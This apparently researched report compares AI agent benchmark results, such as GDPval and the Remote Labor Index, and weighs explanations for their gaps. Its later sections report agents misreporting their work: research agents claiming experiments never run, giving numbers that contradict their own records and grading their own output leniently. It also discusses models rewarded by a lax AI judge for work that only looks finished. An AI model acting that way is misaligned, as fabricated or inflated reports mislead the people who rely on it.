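| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | Full brief and the client's files | At least as good as the freelancer's version | Three human judges | None | Whole projects automated |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Epoch's regular work | About what a new employee gets | Meets every item on a list | Epoch's staff | None | Tasks fit to hand over |
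| METR's 2025 trial | Developers' own to-do lists | Whatever the developer knows | Good enough to submit | Developers and their reviewers | A developer does the work | Change in working time |

SWE-bench Verified and METR's maintainer review are the only two evaluations that judge the same pieces of work. Any other pair differs in several ways at once, so the difference between their scores has no single obvious cause.

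### The same models on different tests

Comparing scores for the same model at least removes differences between models.

| Model | Score elsewhere | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GDPval 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GDPval 71% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | APEX-Agents 30% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | GDPval 84.9%, SWE-bench Verified 82.6%, Agents' Last Exam 24.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench Verified 95.0%, Agents' Last Exam 22.0% | 15.8% |
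| Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 2.0 45.5%, Agents' Last Exam 38.2% | 21.3% |

Fable 5's 95.0% comes from *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied. The guide notes that developers had reported 99 of the leaderboard's 100 scores themselves. An error of a few points would be small compared with the 79-point difference from the Remote Labor Index score.

### The arithmetic of strict standards

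An all-or-nothing standard can turn a fairly good average into a score near zero. Suppose a deliverable has n requirements, the agent meets each with probability p, and success on one doesn't affect the others. Then

P(all met) = pⁿ

With ten requirements and p at 65%, the agent meets all ten only about 1.3% of the time.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
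| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The acceptance rate rises slowly at first and then very fast as agents get better at meeting each requirement. Improving from 65% to 70% on each requirement adds 1.5 points to the acceptance rate, while improving from 90% to 95% adds 25. If every project in the Remote Labor Index had ten independent requirements, the rise in the best score from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean that agents went from meeting 69% of requirements to 92%. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the sixteenfold increase in the score.

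Real failures are not independent, however. An agent that can't build 3D models will miss several requirements of one project and none of another. Suppose it meets each requirement 95% of the time on half of the projects and 35% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 65%, but it now completes about 30% of the projects, nearly all of them in the 95% half. If it met either all or none of each project's requirements, it would complete 65%. In the worst case, an agent always misses the one requirement that calls for judgment and completes nothing, however well it does on the other nine.

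Clustering also allows the completion rate to jump suddenly. If the agent in this example learned to build 3D models as well as it does everything else, its completion rate would rise from 30% to 60%. So a fast rise in acceptance could come from small improvements everywhere or from one new skill, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between them.

Epoch's staff tasks fit this arithmetic. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average but did not meet all the criteria on any of the 11 tasks. If each task had ten independent criteria, each with a 65% chance of being met, the expected number of complete passes would be 0.15, so zero is unsurprising.

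The best measurement of a stricter standard's effect comes from METR's maintainers, because they judged the same fixes that were tested. They rejected roughly half of the apparent successes.

Grading doesn't explain the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index nearly as well. Both count a model's work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's. Even if a stricter judge threw out 60% of GPT-5.5's wins and ties on GDPval, the model would still score 34%, over five times its score on the Remote Labor Index.

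Project length does not seem to explain the models' lower scores on the index, although its projects average 29 hours compared with seven for GDPval. Success on the index did not fall with project length. If each project were a chain of four GDPval-sized tasks, and one failure ruined it, GPT-5 would complete about 2% of projects, GPT-5.2 about 25% and GPT-5.5 about 52%. They actually completed 1.7%, 2.5% and 6.3%, so the close match for GPT-5 looks like a coincidence.

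Requiring reliability also makes a standard stricter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that take two to four hours. Naam's published ratios imply that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If both figures describe similar tasks, raising the required success rate from 46% to 80% makes the feasible task about 15 times shorter, compared with about 5 times on the curve METR fitted in 2025.

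### Missing context

Agents did poorly on Epoch's staff tasks and in METR's 2025 trial, both of which involved knowledge that nobody had written down. APEX-Agents suggests that finding the right information matters too. The top score on it in February 2026 was 30%, by Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, even though GDPval's tasks take people more than three times as long. But Mercor's task writers also used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect the scaffold lowered the scores as well, because it gave models 79 tools to manage, many of which only repackaged Python libraries the models could have used directly.

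Lack of context explains little of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Like GDPval's, its briefs are complete and include all the necessary files, which Brand and Burnham consider fairly realistic for freelance work.

It is often hard to tell whether a model lacked context or used poor judgment. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 for a fun, engaging recreation of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, accurate but joyless. The next was a childish game about ringing bells. After more feedback, the model produced a site on 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months to make. The model made each correction in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out the problem. He can't always tell whether such failures come from the model's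 lack of taste or from his own failure to say what he wanted.

Giving the same request to a few human designers would help show whether the request led to the dull website. If their first versions were also dull, the request was at fault. None of the evaluations of whole deliverables includes this comparison.

### Weakness with professional software and media

The easiest explanation for the difference in scores between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is the type of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing in ordinary office files, while the index's tasks mostly involve producing video, 3D models, graphics and audio. Brand and Burnham say that AI models across the field are weaker at such work than at text.

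Two results give some support to this. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on the index but nearly ties with it on Agents' Last Exam, which is less visual. Success also does not decline as projects get longer.

In early 2025, AI agents struggled to use computers even for short tasks. Epoch AI cited OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of the tasks, and the best agents completed a little over 40%. At that time, the leading models could complete about half of METR's hour-long software tasks. Epoch gave chess as an extreme example of how much results depend on the field. Measured on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or even days.

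Success rates for each category of the index would directly test whether the type of work matters. If Fable 5.2 passed most of the data projects and few of the 3D ones, the type of work would account for much of the remaining shortfall. These rates would be rough, though, because each category has only about ten projects.

Difficulty with images and design programs does not explain every failure. The fixes that METR's maintainers rejected were ordinary code and involved neither. Epoch's staff tasks included graphics, but the models also fell short on designing research projects.

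### How much better elicitation could add

Digital Applied found three different SWE-bench Pro scores for a single model and estimates that the scaffold shifts results by 10 to 20 points. That is enough to reorder a leaderboard, but much too small to explain the gap between 84.9% and 6.3%.

Adding 20 points to GPT-5.5's score on the index would overstate the likely effect, because gains are usually smaller near zero. Raising a score from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds of success by 2.3, and the same multiplication would raise GPT-5.5's score from 6.3% to about 13%. GPT-5.5 had also already run under the improved July conditions.

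Poor elicitation probably matters more for the October 2025 scores and for APEX-Agents, where Brand and Burnham expect a simple coding scaffold to do better. It could also make models look worse at media work than they are, because a model that has to use GIMP instead of Photoshop may fail for reasons that have little to do with design skill.

### Training for what a program can grade

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt, so models should improve fastest on work that can be graded automatically. Most benchmarks use automatic grading too. This account is plausible, and it would explain why models score high on benchmarks but lower when people judge their work.

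To test whether training explains the difference, a developer could train two copies of one model with equal computing power, one on tasks that programs grade and the other on tasks that people grade, and then test both copies on both kinds of task. If training is the cause, each copy should outperform the other on the kind it was trained on. If both copies scored higher on the program-graded tasks by the same margin, those tasks would be easier for language models. Outsiders could run a weaker test by writing new tasks that closely resemble a popular benchmark. A sharp fall in scores would suggest that developers had trained for the benchmark more than for the skill.

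*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looked for uneven progress in public scores by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Reasoning models jumped ahead when they arrived and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had.

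The fourth measure was WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without external tools. Progress on it had not sped up. Epoch suggests this is because developers' recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such an unusual setup. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

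The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have deliberately sought gains. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, but it had no measure of such work to compare. WeirdML doesn't provide one, because a program grades it too. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so the timing doesn't show which of these caused the speedup.

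Part of the speedup may not be real. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark makers choose tasks that separate the current models, so the tests change along with the models. A shift in how people build benchmarks could make both the Epoch index and METR's time horizon appear to accelerate, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speedup than it seems.

Some evidence also counts against the simple version of the training account, in which models are good at whatever a program can check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. A program can measure how much a technique improves a model, but the agents' best efforts achieved only 15% of the published technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars'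 worth of computing. Each check required an expensive experiment, which limits how often a developer could reward success in training, and the task also required a new idea.

Agents' performance also varies within coding. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model, and a single "software" category hides most of this difference.

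Training for automatic grading probably contributes to the gap, but nobody has measured how much. None of the studies behind these scores varied how developers trained the models, and developers keep most details of their training secret. Automatically graded tasks also tend to be clearly specified, based on text and supplied with everything the agent needs, so they differ from other tasks in strictness, context and the media skills required, as well as in grading. In programming, models may have learned much of their skill from the huge amount of public code before being trained to pass tests.

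### When developers quote GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI reported GDPval scores when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic reported a Remote Labor Index score for Fable 5.2. Once such scores help sell models, developers have a reason to train for them. Keeping 230 of the index's projects private stops models from memorizing those projects, but developers can still train models on similar ones. Freelancers received an average of $41 for each past project they supplied to the index. At that price, 10,000 projects would cost $410,000, and paying people to grade the attempts would add a great deal. No published evidence shows that Anthropic or anyone else has bought projects to train models this way.

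If training on projects like those in the index made models better at freelance work in general, their higher scores would be accurate and the training would be useful. The scores would mislead only if the models improved just on such projects. To find out, researchers would need to test the models on projects from categories that the index leaves out, such as back-end development. New projects from the same categories would not be enough, because a model that had practised on those categories would do well on them in either case.

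The choice of grader would also matter. People are too slow to grade every attempt in a large training run, so a developer might use an AI judge. The judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in July accepted far too many of GPT-5.5's deliverables, so a model trained with it would often earn a reward for work that only looks finished.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. Anthropic featured the index when its score had more than doubled, while OpenAI left GDPval out of the evaluation tables for GPT-6 Astra. A reader who follows only launch announcements will see an overly favourable selection of results, even if every number is correct.

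### Whether the gap is growing or closing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they object that most tests of that possibility use tasks where success is easy to verify.

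Kapoor's team ran a different test, according to a Nature Portfolio article reprinted by 虎嗅网. The team gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do its own study and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results two and one out of six.

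The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a credible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some outside experts thought a scaffold with firmer controls would solve part of the problem. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges were comparing the agent's work with their own.

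A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), also found that agents fell far short of scientists' standards. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own research and listed the conditions a good paper had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. Requiring papers to meet every condition could by itself explain why none succeeded, but not why 114 failed an integrity check. Those papers usually claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

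Other observers emphasize how fast models are improving on human-graded work. In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the rise in Remote Labor Index scores was significant. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the trend directly captures how quickly remote work is being automated. Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors.

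Results on research judgment are mixed. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses contending that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

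Whether the gap is growing depends partly on how one measures it, as OpenAI's models show.

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% | 37 points | 23 to 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% | 69 points | 28 to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 79 points | 14 to 1 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the gap grew by ten points while the ratio halved. Lewis's argument applies here too. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. Test scores can rank models, but they don't have equal units, so the difference between scores on two tests has no clear meaning.

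By November, the gap between these two tests had narrowed by either measure. Fable 5.2 has no published GDPval rate, but it scored 41.3% on the index, so its gap can be at most 59 points. Scale's own figure of 21.3% for Opus 5.5 also supports a narrower gap, since the model would need almost 100% on GDPval to match the gap for GPT-5.5. Some narrowing is inevitable once one score approaches its maximum. But human judges decide the index's results, so its rise is good evidence that models are also improving at work that a program can't grade.

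That does not refute Kapoor and colleagues, because the index is not open-ended in their sense. Each project comes with a complete brief and a finished example for comparison, while a researcher has to decide what is worth doing and when to give up. There is fairly strong evidence that agents are weak at such open-ended work, but less that they are falling further behind, because Kapoor's team, Welleck, and Owen and Bye have each published only one round of results. An agent scoring near zero could be improving a good deal without reaching the standard, just as the best score on the index stayed below 5% for months before it rose.

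Naam's figures from OpenAI cover more than one date, but many of the research tasks they measure are ordinary programming, so the figures don't separate open-ended work from the rest. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models and better scaffolds. If the original authors keep grading out of six, the scores will show partial progress long before any paper is good enough to accept.
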